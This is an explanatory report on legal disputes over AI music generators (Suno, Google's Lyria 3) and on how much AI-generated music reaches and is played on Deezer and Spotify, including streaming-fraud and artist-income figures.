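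The claim for information is stronger, because a label can identify a licensed recording without knowing its price. Warner says it has no duty to notify the union when no agreement covers the use. The union replied that a label could then avoid the rule by never giving notice, according to Music Business Worldwide's *US musicians’ union files opposition to Universal and Warner motions to dismiss*.

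Judge Edgardo Ramos seemed to have some sympathy for the musicians. He asked Universal why it shouldn't pay the people who made the music, and he compared the dispute to the one over sampling in rap, which artists, unions and labels eventually settled by negotiation. Universal's lawyer agreed that the company had to work out with the union how musicians would benefit. The two sides still disagree, partly over bargaining power. If a court says musicians are already entitled to payment, they can negotiate over the amount, but otherwise they first have to persuade the labels to pay at all. The judge paused the exchange of evidence and encouraged the talks, which were due to resume on 3 November.

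### Who can license a musician's name?

A licence from a label may not settle every legal claim, even if everyone on the recording gets paid. On 31 August 2026, the singer-songwriter Jason Isbell and three other musicians filed a proposed class action, a lawsuit on behalf of a much larger group, against Suno. Their case rests mainly on the right of publicity, a person's right to control the commercial use of their name, voice and likeness, and makes no copyright claim. Isbell, Lowery and colleagues (2026) argue in *Class Action Complaint* that this right belongs to the performer "regardless of who owns any copyright" in the recording.

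The Trichordist's *Human Made, Human Paid* (2026) extends the point to the session musicians' dispute, arguing that a label that acquires a recording does not automatically acquire the players' identities. The Trichordist is an artists' rights blog associated with David Lowery, one of Isbell's co-plaintiffs, so it is arguing for his side.

The complaint includes tests in which the only prompt was a musician's name. For "Ed Calle", the name of a Florida saxophonist who is one of the plaintiffs, Suno made two Latin jazz songs, both called "Ed Calle", with a picture of a saxophone under palm trees. For "buddy guy", it made an electric Chicago blues song. The plaintiffs say the singer resembles the guitarist Buddy Guy in tone and phrasing.

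Suno had said publicly that its filters stop people from using artists' names as prompts, but the tests suggest that many names got through. The tests are less conclusive about what the model learned from each musician. A Suno spokesperson said its current models turn an artist's name into a general description of the music. A description such as "Latin jazz with saxophone" would be enough to produce the Calle songs. It would not easily explain a close copy of Guy's voice, but the complaint offers only the plaintiffs' own judgement of that resemblance.

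The plaintiffs claim no ownership of any genre or style and object only to the commercial use of a person's identity, according to Music Business Worldwide's *Jason Isbell and David Lowery are suing Suno in a class action*. *Suno Asks Judge to Dismiss Isbell Likeness Suit, Citing First Amendment* (Klein, 2026) reported that Suno argued in November that the First Amendment protects using an artist's name to describe a style. Musicians and critics often describe songs by naming other artists, but whether a company may sell a service that responds to those names is a harder question.

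The dispute over Suno's newest model, v6, concerns musicians' identities as well as copyright. Suno told Axios that it had built v6 from the ground up with licensed Warner music and data from its own users, and that its agreements share revenue with rights holders (*Suno launches new AI music models with Warner, BMG*, 2026). The musicians amended their complaint on 24 November to cover v6. They say it still responds to names, producing folk-punk led by an accordion for "Franz Nicolay" and salsa with trombones and Colón's name in the lyrics for "Willie Colón". Nicolay, Colón's estate and The Chicks were among 16 new plaintiffs.

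The next day, Judge Angel Kelley denied Suno's request to dismiss the case. Kelley did so "in light of the new filing", because the musicians had just replaced the complaint Suno was attacking. Suno can make its arguments again, and the court has yet to rule on them. Houghton (2026), in *16 Artists Join Suno Class Action As Judge Denies Dismissal*, probably overstates the decision by concluding that prompts with artists' names were fast becoming a major legal liability.

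Google is not a defendant in the Isbell case, but its rule for prompts that name an artist is much like the one Suno describes. If the court decided that this kind of prompt infringes a performer's rights, Google could face the same claim even if it had a licence for every recording used in training.

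## Did Google train Lyria 3 on musicians' songs without permission?

Google has not disclosed whose recordings it used to train Lyria 3, and there appears to be no court ruling yet on whether it needed permission. A group of independent musicians sued the company in Illinois on 6 March 2026, 19 days before the release of Lyria 3 Pro. Google replied that the musicians had no evidence it had used their songs, and that they had licensed such use anyway by putting their music on YouTube. The musicians' most quoted figures, 44 million clips and 280,000 hours of music, come from research papers about older Google models.

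### What Google said about its training material

When Google launched Lyria 3 Pro, it said it had trained Lyria 3 on material that it and YouTube have "a right to use under our terms of service, partner agreements ...". Very little of this requires an artist's agreement. People accept the terms of service when they upload to YouTube, and Google can count that as permission even if they never thought about AI. A partner such as a record label can sign an agreement without asking each of its artists. "Applicable law" may allow some copying without permission.

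Google did not claim that artists had agreed to AI training or that it had paid them for it, and it did not disclose how much of the material it had used on each of these grounds. In February it had said only that it was "very mindful of copyright and partner agreements", according to Music Business Worldwide's *Indie artists sue Google, claiming it mined music from YouTube*. When journalists later asked whether it trains Lyria on YouTube videos, Google declined to comment, according to Ferra.ru's *Google использовала песни с YouTube для обучения ИИ* (2026), which cited The Verge.

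### The musicians and their claims

The plaintiffs in *Complaint* (2026), by their law firm Loevy & Loevy, are ten musicians and the company of the R&B band Attack the Sound. The musicians include David Woulard, a Chicago firefighter who sings with the band, and Stan and James Burjek, a father and son who record folk rock in a home studio. Berk Ergoz, Hamza Jilani, Maatkara Wilson and Arjun Singh play in the Chicago band Directrix, and Michael Mell is a songwriter and producer in Atlanta.

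The other two, Sam Kogon and Magnus Fiennes, earn money by licensing or writing music for film and television. Fiennes composed the score for the BBC series *Death in Paradise*. Their work is closest to the uses that Google advertises for Lyria. Everyone except Kogon had already sued Suno and Udio.

The musicians want to represent independent artists across the United States in a class action. They are asking for damages and an order to destroy the training copies. Where necessary, they also want Google to delete or change its models' parameters, which could cost it far more than a licence fee. Their complaint does not name Lyria 3 Pro, which did not exist yet, but probably covers it, because the complaint applies to Google's music generators in general and to a period that runs until the final judgment.

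On 8 June, Google (2026) filed a motion to dismiss, a request to end the case before trial. The table lists the musicians' claims and Google's main replies, except its argument about the YouTube licence.

| Claim | What the musicians allege | Google's main reply |
|---|---|---|
| Direct copyright infringement | Google copied recordings, compositions and lyrics for training and passed copies to others | Mell and Directrix sued over works they had not registered |
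| Contributory and vicarious infringement | Google helps its users to make infringing songs and profits from them | The musicians identify no infringing song |
| Removing or falsifying copyright information | Google stripped out artists' names and song titles, then credited new songs to its users | The musicians do not specify what information each recording carried |
| Circumvention | Google bypassed technical locks on music services | It had no need to, because the musicians gave it access |
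| False endorsement | Songs made with an artist's name in the prompt suggest that the artist approved | There is no example, and the plaintiffs are not well known enough |
| False advertising | Google misled customers about where its training music came from | Its statements did not cost the musicians any business |
| Illinois biometric privacy law | Google extracted "voiceprints", measurements that can identify a singer, without written consent | The musicians point to no step at which it isolated anyone's voice |
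| Illinois right of publicity | Google used the musicians' voices and identities commercially | No known output contains a plaintiff's voice |
| Illinois consumer laws and unjust enrichment | Google deceived buyers and kept money it had no right to | The consumer claims repeat the federal ones, and unjust enrichment is not a separate claim in Illinois |

Google's statement about its "right to use" the material is part of the false advertising claim. The musicians argue that it misled customers, who would not have used Lyria 3 if they had known about the training data. That is hard to prove because many customers may not care, and the musicians would also have to show that the statement itself caused them to lose work.

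The registration problem looks easier to solve. American copyright owners must register a work before they can sue over it, and Mell and Directrix wrote that they had applied or would soon apply. If the judge dismisses their copyright claims for lack of registration, they can probably refile them after registering.

### Where the 44 million clips come from

On its first page, the complaint accuses Google of copying "at least 44 million clips and 280,000 hours of music". The number of clips and the number of hours come from separate papers on separate models.

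Google researchers used the 44 million clips to train MuLan, a model they described in 2022. MuLan does not make music but converts recordings and written descriptions into numbers, so that a song and a good description of it get similar ones. The researchers collected about 50 million internet music videos, took 30 seconds of sound from each and kept roughly 44 million clips after filtering, or nearly 370,000 hours. They paired the clips with text such as video titles, comments and playlist names.

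The 280,000 hours were the main training set for MusicLM, a music generator from 2023. That set had five million clips, so the average clip was almost three and a half minutes long, and many were probably whole songs.

The researchers trained MusicLM on recordings that MuLan had converted into numbers. When a user typed a prompt, MuLan converted the words in the same way. The researchers wrote that this method "eliminates the need for captions at training time altogether", so they could use huge collections of music that nobody had described by hand. According to Loevy & Loevy, neither paper mentions a licence or names a rights holder who gave permission.

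None of these figures describes the training data for Lyria 3, which Google has never published. The musicians' lawyers acknowledge this later in the complaint. They allege that Lyria's datasets were larger and that Google stored its copies and reused them for each new version, but only "on information and belief", a phrase plaintiffs use for things they believe but cannot yet prove.

Google has also changed its methods since MusicLM. The older generator turned recordings into numerical codes called tokens and predicted them one at a time, much as a chatbot predicts words. Lyria 3 uses latent diffusion and learned from captioned recordings. The complaint's description of the training process therefore fits MusicLM better than Lyria 3. That mismatch is weak evidence about which songs Google used, because the same recordings can train either kind of model.

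### Other evidence about Lyria's training data

The complaint draws on several other reports and disclosures. The most relevant is a January 2024 Billboard article, in which four anonymous sources with knowledge of Google's negotiations with record labels said the company had trained a music model on copyrighted major-label recordings and approached the labels only afterwards. But the article appeared two years before Lyria 3, and Google may have signed agreements or replaced some of the recordings since.

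Business Insider reported in November 2024 that Google had shelved an internal music generator called Orca over copyright concerns. This suggests Google knew about the legal risk, but it does not show what Lyria was trained on. The lawyers make a similar point about Udio. Four researchers whom Google had credited as core contributors to the first Lyria model left to found Udio, and record labels later sued the company over its training data.

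The lawyers also compare Lyria 3 with Magenta RealTime, which Google released for anyone to download in June 2025. Google said it trained that model on about 190,000 hours of stock music, mostly instrumental. The lawyers argue that Lyria 3 sounds better because Google trained it on copyrighted songs, and that the difference in quality measures what Google took. This argument is weak because the two models differ in more than their training data. Magenta RealTime is a fairly small research model for playing music live. The comparison does show that Google can describe its training data when it chooses to.

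More seriously, the musicians believe that Google also trained on recordings from Content ID, the system YouTube uses to find unauthorised copies of songs. Rights holders supply it with full recordings, and its database holds more than 50 million of them. If this is true, Google used recordings that their owners had handed over for protection. The complaint contains no direct evidence that Google did so.

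So Google probably trained some of its music models on a great deal of commercially released music, but it is much less certain that Lyria 3 was trained on any particular song by Woulard or the Burjeks.

### Can the musicians show that Google used their songs?

Google's lawyers began their motion by calling the musicians' lawsuit an "unsupported hypothesis that Google trained on their specific works." They said its only basis was that the songs were on YouTube while Google was developing Lyria. They did not deny in the motion that Google had used the songs.

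Only Google knows which recordings it used, so the musicians are unlikely to find out without a court's help. Complete Music Update's *Google says any music uploaded to YouTube is fair game* criticised Google DeepMind for being vague about its training data and noted that Google's lawyers were now using that vagueness against the musicians. Such information usually comes out in discovery, the stage of an American lawsuit in which each side must hand over relevant documents. In the *Joint Initial Status Report* (Kimbarovsky, Schapiro and colleagues, 2026), which lawyers for both sides filed on 27 May, Google said it would ask the court to pause discovery until it ruled on the motion. The musicians said they would oppose this.

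A similar argument has worked for Google before. In September 2025, a federal judge in California dismissed claims about ten of its AI models because the plaintiffs had not connected their works to those models, according to Bloomberg Law's *Google Wins Partial Victory in AI Training Copyright Lawsuit* (2025). Some infringement claims in that case went ahead.

In the Illinois case, however, the argument is of limited help to Google. A judge considering a motion to dismiss generally assumes that the plaintiffs' plausible factual claims are true and asks whether they would win if so, without weighing evidence. Google's lawyers accepted this standard and argued that the lawsuit fails even if Google did use the songs.

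Google had a better chance of defeating the claims about Lyria's output. The complaint includes no Lyria song that resembles a plaintiff's song or voice, whereas the musicians in the Isbell case against Suno submitted test results. A recent Supreme Court decision, *Cox v. Sony*, also helps Google. The court ruled that a company is responsible for its users' infringement only if it encouraged them to infringe or tailored its service to that purpose. The musicians wrote their complaint before the court published the decision on 25 March, the day Google released Lyria 3 Pro.

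The direct infringement claims concern the copies Google allegedly made for training, so the musicians can win them without showing an infringing output. For songs their owners had registered, Google's motion relies almost entirely on the YouTube licence.

### The YouTube licence

Google argues as follows:

1. The musicians made their songs available on YouTube, as they state in their own complaint.
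2. To do so, each of them accepted YouTube's terms of service.
3. In those terms, they licensed their uploads to YouTube and its affiliates. The licence is "worldwide, non-exclusive, royalty-free, sublicensable and transferable", and it lets these companies "reproduce, distribute, [and] prepare derivative works".
4. The affiliates are the other companies in the Alphabet group, which include Google.
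5. Copyright owners cannot sue a company for infringement if it did what their licence allows.

The quotations are from the 2019 version of the terms. Some of the musicians first accepted versions from 2008 or 2012, which Google describes as equally broad. Those versions let YouTube use uploads in connection with its own business and its affiliates' businesses. Google cited two court decisions, from 2020 and 2022, that were based on YouTube's terms. Both predate the first Lyria model, so neither could have settled whether the licence covers training Lyria.

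The musicians' law firm, Loevy & Loevy, had already answered this argument in March: "A terms-of-service provision is not a training license." The firm argued that artists upload music on the understanding that YouTube will host it, promote it and help them earn money from it, "not repurpose it as raw material for a competing product". It also pointed out that YouTube's terms forbid people from copying songs without permission. This doesn't help the musicians much, because the ban applies to YouTube's users, while Google is relying on rights that uploaders give to YouTube.

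Google has a reasonable case if the agreement is read literally, because training a model involves copying recordings and "reproduce" means copy. The musicians need the judge to consider what the two sides thought they were agreeing to. An artist who uploaded a song in 2012 could hardly have expected YouTube's owner to use it to build a song generator.

It is also uncertain whether all the musicians accepted the terms. Google's lawyers wrote that the musicians had uploaded their files directly, but the parts of the complaint the lawyers cited are less clear. Directrix sends its songs to YouTube and other services through a distributor, EmuBands. Mell's entry lists five services that carry his music, but not YouTube, although the lawyers write elsewhere that all the plaintiffs' works were on YouTube. Fiennes owns the music in *Freefonix*, a children's series whose episodes are on YouTube,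 but the complaint does not state who uploaded them.

If a distributor delivered a song, its contract with YouTube may matter more than YouTube's public terms. A fan who uploaded a song had no rights to license. Less than two weeks before Google filed its motion, both sides listed as an open question whether any of the musicians had uploaded their work and agreed to the terms. The judge may be unable to answer that from the complaint alone, which could be a reason to let the case continue.

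Even a valid licence would not cover recordings that Google obtained elsewhere, and the musicians allege, again on information and belief, that it took some from other music services. Google also concedes that the licence does not cover the biometric privacy claim, because Illinois law requires a separate written release, but it argues that federal copyright law overrides that claim.

By early December 2026, there appeared to be no published ruling on the motion.

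### Why Google did not start with fair use

Fair use is a rule in American copyright law that allows some copying without permission. Courts consider the purpose of the copying, the kind of work, how much of it the defendant copied, and the effect on the market for the original. AI companies often rely on it. In May, Google listed six defences it expected to raise, with the licence first and fair use last. It left fair use out of the motion.

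Google argues that the licence already gives it the musicians' permission. If it also claimed fair use, it would be arguing that it didn't need their permission. A defendant may raise both defences, even though they contradict each other in everyday terms.

The licence could also help Google win much sooner. A judge may be able to decide what a contract means by reading it, while fair use usually requires evidence about how the model works and whether its songs replace human ones. Music publishers are still fighting Anthropic, another AI company, over its use of song lyrics. At a hearing in late October 2026, the judge called Anthropic's fair use arguments "slippery" and complained that she couldn't get clear answers about its models' outputs, according to Law360's *'I Can't Get An Answer'*.

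A fair use victory for Google would encourage every company that trains AI on music, while a victory based on the licence would mainly help companies that run platforms where people upload their work. Suno and TikTok's owner, ByteDance, have no such agreement with YouTube's musicians. YouTube creators accuse ByteDance of taking millions of their videos to train AI. Law360's *ByteDance Can't Shake YouTubers' AI Video Copyright Suit* reports that in October a judge refused to dismiss their lawsuit and found it plausible that ByteDance had bypassed some of YouTube's technical protections. Google can answer a similar accusation by saying that it already had the files.

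RouteNote expects that a decision in Google's favor would strengthen the argument that existing platform terms cover AI training. Independent artists would be affected most, because a major label can negotiate its own contract with YouTube, but an unsigned musician has to accept the standard terms or give up a major source of listeners and income.

The licence is also "royalty-free", so if Google is right about the licence, it owes the musicians nothing extra for training. Music Business Worldwide's *Google moves to dismiss indie artists' Lyria 3 AI training lawsuit* notes that Google had mentioned the more than $8 billion YouTube paid the music industry in the year to June 2025, which came from advertising and subscriptions.

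### The Munich ruling against Suno

On 31 July 2026, the Munich Regional Court went further than any court has in the Google case, ruling against Suno in a lawsuit brought by GEMA, which collects royalties for songwriters and composers in Germany. Constantin reported that the ruling covered both memorised works and infringing outputs. A model has memorised a song if it has retained enough of it to reproduce recognisable parts.

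The difference between the two matters for Google because of its filters on lyrics and singers' voices. Constantin observed that these filters target nearly the same conduct for which the court held Suno liable. They can stop a user from receiving a copied song, but they do not remove the song from the model. If courts treat memorisation as infringement in itself, a good filter will not be a complete defence.

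The court also applied its ruling to training done entirely in the United States. A company might otherwise hope to avoid European law by training its models elsewhere. Google offers Lyria 3.5 to Gemini users worldwide, so German rights holders could try the same reasoning against it.

They would face obstacles that GEMA did not, because Google would probably rely on YouTube's terms, a defence that Suno did not have. A German court would then have to decide whether songwriters who had already assigned their rights to GEMA could grant a licence through those terms. The ruling may also not be final, since regional court decisions can generally be appealed. It is unclear whether Suno has done so.

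The judge in Illinois does not have to follow a German court, and the evidence is different. GEMA's case concerned particular works that Suno's models had memorised, whereas the musicians suing Google have not yet produced an example of Lyria reproducing one of their songs.

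## How much AI-generated music reaches streaming services, and how much is played?

Deezer, a French streaming service, receives nearly 90,000 fully AI-generated tracks a day, and on peak days they make up more than half of its new music. They get only 1–3% of the plays. In some months of 2025, up to 85% of those plays were fraudulent. No company appears to have published a count of tracks made with Lyria 3 Pro.

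The two figures Engadget quoted at the launch were about Spotify, and both were misleading. The figure of 50,000 AI-generated tracks a day probably came from Deezer's count of its own uploads. Spotify did delete 75 million tracks, but it called them spam and never said that AI had made them all.

### Deezer's count of uploads

Deezer (2025) began publishing its count of fully AI-generated tracks in January 2025, when it introduced an AI detector, software that uses only the audio to estimate whether a model made a track. The count normally leaves out AI-assisted tracks.

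| Date of Deezer's announcement | Fully AI-generated tracks a day | Share of daily uploads |
|---|---|---|
| 24 January 2025 | About 10,000 | 10% |
| 16 April 2025 | More than 20,000 | 18% |
| 20 June 2025 | More than 20,000 | 18% |
| 11 September 2025 | More than 30,000 | 28% |
| 12 November 2025 | About 50,000 | 34% |
| 29 January 2026 (last before Lyria 3 Pro) | About 60,000 | 39% |
| 20 April 2026 (first after Lyria 3 Pro) | Almost 75,000 | 44% |
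| 21 July 2026 | About 90,000 | More than 50% at the peak in June |
| 13 October 2026 | Nearly 90,000 | More than 50% on peak days |

Some of these figures may be repeats. When Deezer started labelling albums that contain AI-generated tracks in June 2025 (Deezer, 2025), it gave the same numbers it had published in April (Deezer, 2025). The October 2026 figure in Wendel's *AI music toggle lets users filter content* (2026) has almost the same wording as the one in Deezer's *AI music has surpassed 50% of new music uploads* (2026), published in July. Uploads may have levelled off since June, or Deezer may not have updated the number.

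AI songs passed 50% of uploads to Deezer "on peak days" in June, according to Deezer's notes, so the average for the month could have been a little lower. The Next Web's *Over half the music uploaded to Deezer is now AI* (2026) reported that they made up more than half of all uploads that month, and Deezer's own headline gave the same impression.

Deezer's figures also allow a rough estimate of how much other music it receives. In January 2025, 10,000 fully AI-generated tracks a day made up 10% of uploads, which leaves about 90,000 other tracks. The equivalent estimates are about 94,000 a day in January 2026 and 95,000 in April. The published figures are rounded, and those for September 2025 give only 77,000, so small changes mean little. Still, nearly all the growth in Deezer's uploads seems to have come from AI.

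### Uploads, catalogue and streams

AI's share of daily uploads counts only new arrivals. Its share of a service's catalogue changes more slowly, because the catalogue contains everything the service has received and kept over many years. Neither figure measures how much of the music people play is AI-generated.

Paste Magazine's *Over half of new Deezer uploads are AI-generated* compared the 13.4 million AI-generated tracks that Deezer detected in 2025 with a catalogue of 120 million songs and put the AI-generated share at "roughly 1%". The correct figure is about 11%, and it covers only one year of detections.

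By the end of August 2026, Deezer had detected more than 42 million AI-generated tracks. If all of them were still available, they would make up about a third of a catalogue of 120 million. The true share is probably lower, because Deezer announced in July that it would delete AI-generated tracks that had been used for fraud or not played for six months. Deezer does not appear to publish the share itself.

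The total of 42 million is also hard to reconcile with the daily figures. Subtracting the 2025 detections leaves almost 29 million for the first eight months of 2026, but even 90,000 tracks a day throughout those months would add up to only about 22 million. Deezer doesn't explain the difference. It may have rescanned older recordings with an improved detector, so some tracks counted in 2026 may have arrived before then.

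AI-generated music makes up a much smaller share of streams than of uploads. Deezer's *28% of all music delivered to streaming is now fully AI-generated* (2025) put its share of streams at about 0.5%. In January 2026, Deezer (2026) said the share was up to 3%, and the company has since given a range of 1–3%. The share has probably risen, but without monthly figures it is impossible to say when or how steadily.

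Deezer's estimate of the fraudulent share of streams of AI-generated tracks also rose, from "up to 70%" to "up to 85%". The share varied in 2025 "depending on the month", so 85% describes the worst month rather than the whole year. Deezer's *AI-generated tracks now represent 44% of all new uploaded music* (2026) gives 85% without this qualification near the top, while its background notes still give the older 70%.

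The 1–3% range includes fraudulent plays. If AI-generated tracks received 3% of all streams on Deezer and 85% of those were fraudulent, genuine listening to these tracks made up less than 0.5% of all streams. That share could have been higher in a month with less fraud.

AI-generated tracks also account for only a minority of the fraudulent streams on Deezer. The company found that 8% of all streams in its catalogue were fraudulent in 2025. Its highest figures for AI-generated tracks are 3% of all streams, with 85% of those plays fraudulent. Even on those figures, fraudulent plays of AI-generated tracks would be about 2.6% of all streams, or roughly a third of the fraud. The rest involved recordings that Deezer had not identified as fully AI-generated.

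Michigan Public's *AI music is flooding streaming platforms* (2026) reported no sustained rise in listening to match the uploads. It also described a survey by Luminate, a music data company, in which interest in AI music fell between May and November as some people's views changed from positive to negative. About a third of respondents were indifferent.

However, AI music's share of streams on Deezer is low partly because the service keeps the AI-generated tracks it detects out of recommendations, which it says drastically limits how many listeners they reach. Its figures therefore cannot show how much AI music people would play on a service that recommended it.

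### Why upload songs that few people will hear?

Most of the AI-generated tracks that Deezer receives are never played at all, as MusicRadar's *10,000 AI-generated tracks are being uploaded to Deezer every day* reported when the count began. Deezer says the main purpose of uploading them is fraud, which does not need an audience. A typical scheme works like this:

1. Someone generates thousands of songs and sends them to streaming services through a distributor.
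2. Bots or fake accounts play each song a modest number of times.
3. Unless the service notices, it counts the plays and pays the uploader from the royalty pool.

A large number of plays is suspicious if they all go to one unknown song, but ten plays a day for each of 10,000 songs add up to 100,000 daily plays without any one song standing out. Making 10,000 recordings used to be the hard part, but at the price Google charged developers for Lyria 3 Pro, it would cost $800.

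Fake plays can also lead to real ones. Fraudsters design some songs to trigger algorithmic recommendations, according to The Star's *Deezer licenses AI music detection tool to French royalty agency Sacem* (2026). If the service's software treats bot plays as real interest, it may recommend the song to people who have never heard of the artist.

Some people who pay for fake plays don't see it as theft. According to WIPO, the United Nations agency for intellectual property, companies that sell bot plays market them to musicians as a legitimate way to grow. But fake plays take money from others because streaming services have a limited amount to share out.

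Spotify describes several other ways to exploit its payments, which grew from $1 billion in 2014 to $10 billion in 2024. Spammers upload duplicates of the same recording, choose titles and artist names that will appear in popular searches, or release artificially short tracks, which let a listener or bot play more songs in an hour. None of these tricks requires AI, although Spotify says AI tools have made them easier.

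People can have honest reasons to upload a song that hardly anyone will hear. A hobbyist may want friends to find it on Spotify. Someone else may release a hundred songs in the hope that one becomes popular, which makes sense when each costs almost nothing to make. Many human musicians also release songs that few people listen to.

Deezer's evidence does not show how common these reasons are. Deezer can detect when bots have played a track, but most AI-generated tracks on the service have no plays, which leaves no evidence of why someone uploaded them. Fraudsters may not have used some of them yet, and others may have failed to find listeners. The Next Web wrote in a headline that most of the AI music uploaded to Deezer "is fraud", but the 85% figure refers to streams, not songs.

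Deezer also has a commercial interest in AI music being seen as a serious threat, because it has sold its detector to other companies since January 2026. Outsiders cannot easily check its figures, though its commercial interest is no reason to think they are false.

### Did Spotify receive 50,000 AI-generated tracks a day?

Engadget's figure for Spotify is the same one Deezer (2025) published for its own service in November 2025. Spotify does not appear to have published a daily count of AI-generated tracks, so Engadget most likely attributed Deezer's figure to the wrong company. The figure was also out of date by the launch of Lyria 3 Pro, as Deezer had raised its count to 60,000 in January.

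Deezer's headlines make it easy to mistake its figures for industry-wide ones. Its September 2025 announcement referred to "all music delivered to streaming", although Deezer had measured only deliveries to its own service.

The number may still be fairly close for Spotify, because distributors usually send the same song to many services. In 2025, Luminate counted about 99,000 new recordings a day across platforms, while Deezer received about 107,000, according to AAA Backstage's *AI-generated music now accounts for 28% of daily uploads on Deezer*. Deezer is much smaller than Spotify, but it seems to receive most of the same new music.

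TechCentral.ie's *Spotify removes 75m AI ‘slop’ tracks from its platform* (2026) reported that Spotify received about 100,000 new tracks a day and that AI accounted for roughly 44% of new music on streaming services, which would mean 44,000 AI-generated tracks a day. But the 44% matches Deezer's April figure, when Deezer was receiving about 170,000 tracks a day. If Spotify was receiving a similar number, both the 100,000 total and Engadget's 50,000 are too low, and between 60,000 and 75,000 AI-generated tracks a day would have reached Spotify in March 2026.

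This estimate, which only Spotify could confirm or correct, assumes that distributors treat the two services alike. Fraudsters may prefer Spotify because it pays out more money, or avoid it if they expect to get caught there.

### Spotify's 75 million deleted tracks

Engadget's other figure came from an announcement on 25 September 2025, in which Spotify said it had removed "over 75 million spammy tracks" in the previous 12 months. Spotify described that year as one of explosive growth in AI tools but did not say how many of the removed tracks were AI-generated, although Engadget treated all of them as AI music.

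Other publications had made the same change much earlier. The day after Spotify's announcement, Hinton (2025), in *Spotify announces AI crackdown, removes 75 million tracks from platform*, described the 75 million as spammy tracks "made with generative AI tools". By July 2026, TechSpot's *Spotify is deleting millions of AI-generated music tracks to fend off spammers* described them as AI-generated tracks removed "in 2025 alone", although Spotify's 12-month period began in the autumn of 2024.

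AI probably did not make all 75 million tracks. Deezer detected 13.4 million AI-generated tracks in all of 2025, less than a fifth as many. Spotify may attract more spam than Deezer, and may have removed tracks that had accumulated over several years. But AI music was much less common in those earlier years, so a large backlog would probably have contained many duplicates and other conventional spam.

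Spotify used the same number in 2026. In July, TechCentral.ie reported that Sam Duboff, a Spotify executive responsible for artist marketing and policy, had said the company had removed more than 75 million spam-like tracks. Spotify repeated the total in a statement on 20 October, according to Stereogum's *Spotify Rolls Out AI Persona Badges, Removes 75 Million “Spammy Tracks”* (2026). Houghton (2026), in *Spotify Excludes 50M AI Slop Tracks from Recommendations*, dated the deletions to "earlier this year".

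Spotify did not say what period the October total covered, according to EconoTimes' *Spotify Excludes More Than 50 Million Tracks From Recommendations* (2026). There are three possible explanations:

- **Spotify repeated the figure from September 2025.** This is the most likely, because the wording and the number are the same.
- **It is a running total.** Spotify would then have deleted hardly any spam in the 13 months after its first announcement, which is difficult to believe of a company that was introducing a new spam filter.
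- **It is a new count that happens to match the old one.** This is possible, since "more than 75 million" is a loose description, but Spotify would have had good reason to point out that it had deleted another 75 million.

In the October announcement, Spotify gave a new figure, saying it had excluded more than 50 million "slop and spam" tracks from recommendations. EconoTimes says this was in 2026, while McNeal (2026), in *Spotify’s war on AI slop has already wiped tens of millions*, says it was over the past year. Holt (2026), in *Spotify is dancing around its AI 'slop and spam' problem*, pointed out that people may still be able to find these tracks by searching for them.

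Some coverage confused the two figures. The headline *Spotify Removes 75 Million Songs Identified as ‘AI-Generated Slop or Spam’* (Paul, 2026) applied the description of the 50 million to the 75 million. Adding the figures to get 125 million would also be a mistake, because some tracks could be in both totals if Spotify first stopped recommending them and later deleted them.

Spotify combines the results of AI detectors with listeners' reactions, upload patterns and each track's metadata, so the 50 million is not a count of AI-generated music either. The figure could include a human recording that someone has uploaded 500 times and leave out an AI-generated song that listeners enjoy.

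### How much of it comes from Lyria?

There appears to be no published count of Lyria tracks on any streaming service. TechCentral.ie named Suno and Google Lyria among the causes of the increase, but gave no number for either. Deezer usually names Suno and Udio as the most prolific generators, and some of its 2026 publications also list Riffusion.

Deezer's list mentions Riffusion, which Google's Flow Music grew out of. Deezer doesn't say whether it means Riffusion's own older model or is using the old name for whatever Flow Music produces now, so the list may or may not cover Lyria.

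Deezer could probably say how much AI-generated music on its service comes from Lyria. It says its detector can identify which model made a track from distinctive traces in the audio, but it has published only totals for all models combined. It also hasn't said whether it trained the detector on Lyria's output, although it claims the detector has some ability to recognise music from models it hasn't studied.

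There is no direct count of Lyria 3 Pro tracks, so the best available evidence is the trend in Deezer's figures. Most of the increase came before Lyria 3 Pro. Deezer was already receiving 60,000 AI-generated tracks a day in January 2026, two thirds of the figure it later gave for June. Even if Lyria 3 Pro had made every additional track since January, it would account for only a third of June's daily total. Its real share is probably far smaller, since people had other generators throughout this period.

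That limit does not hold if uploads from other generators fell. Believe began blocking songs from Suno's models in April, and some of Suno's users may have switched to Flow Music, which Believe started promoting in May. Lyria's share could then have grown without changing the total.

The speed of the increase doesn't suggest that Lyria 3 Pro caused it either. The daily count rose fastest between September and November 2025, by about 10,000 a month. Between January and April 2026, it rose by about 5,000 a month. Music Business Worldwide's *75,000 AI-generated tracks now flood Deezer daily* called the April figure a "sharp escalation", but Deezer published it only 26 days after Google released the model, so most of that growth probably came before the release. Between April and June, growth picked up again to 7,000 or 8,000 a month. Lyria 3 Pro or any other generator may have contributed to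 this.

If Deezer's detector failed to recognise Lyria songs, they would be counted among the non-AI uploads, and a large number of them would look like a sudden rise in human music. No such rise is visible. Estimated uploads not identified as AI were about 94,000 a day in January, 95,000 in April and around 90,000 in June, though the June figure would be somewhat higher if AI's average share was below 50%. These estimates could easily be wrong by several thousand, so a large number of undetected Lyria songs is unlikely, but a smaller number is possible.

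Google is in a better position than Deezer to count Lyria songs on YouTube, because it owns the service and could search the music there for its SynthID watermark. It does not appear to have published the results of any such search.

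## Has AI-generated music cut artists' income?

AI-generated music has cost artists some money, but the figures in the launch coverage of Lyria 3 Pro don't show how much. The best-documented loss comes from a fraud in which a North Carolina musician collected about $8 million in royalties by having bots play AI-generated songs. Of the two percentages the press cites most often, "nearly 80%" is the share of musicians in a British survey who worry about competition from AI, and "nearly 25%" is a forecast of the revenue at risk in 2028, so neither measures actual losses.

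The music industry's total revenue has kept growing, though particular musicians can lose income without it showing in the total. Composers of music for adverts, games and videos probably have more to lose than recording artists, and their losses are harder to see.

### What musicians told PRS for Music

More than 2,630 members of PRS for Music took part in its survey, according to Moore (2026), in *Four in five creators worried about AI-generated music competing with human-created music*. They answered in September 2025, as MusicRadar's *It is clear why creators are concerned* reported, about five months before Google released Lyria 3. Two of the results concern money:

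- 79% agreed that they were worried about AI-generated music competing with human-created music, up five percentage points from August 2023.
- 76% agreed that AI "has the potential to negatively affect" creators' livelihoods, also more than in 2023.

The News International merged the two, reporting that nearly 80% of musicians feared both competition and an effect on their income. The percentages are so close that this hardly matters. More importantly, neither question covered whether a member had earned less. A songwriter could agree with both statements after the best year of their career, and someone who expects only slight harm ten years from now can agree that AI has the potential to do harm.

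More than 70% of the respondents said they understood how AI music creation works, 19 points more than in 2023. PRS for Music concluded that "greater understanding is leading to greater concern", but understanding and concern could also both have risen because AI music became much better and more common in those two years.

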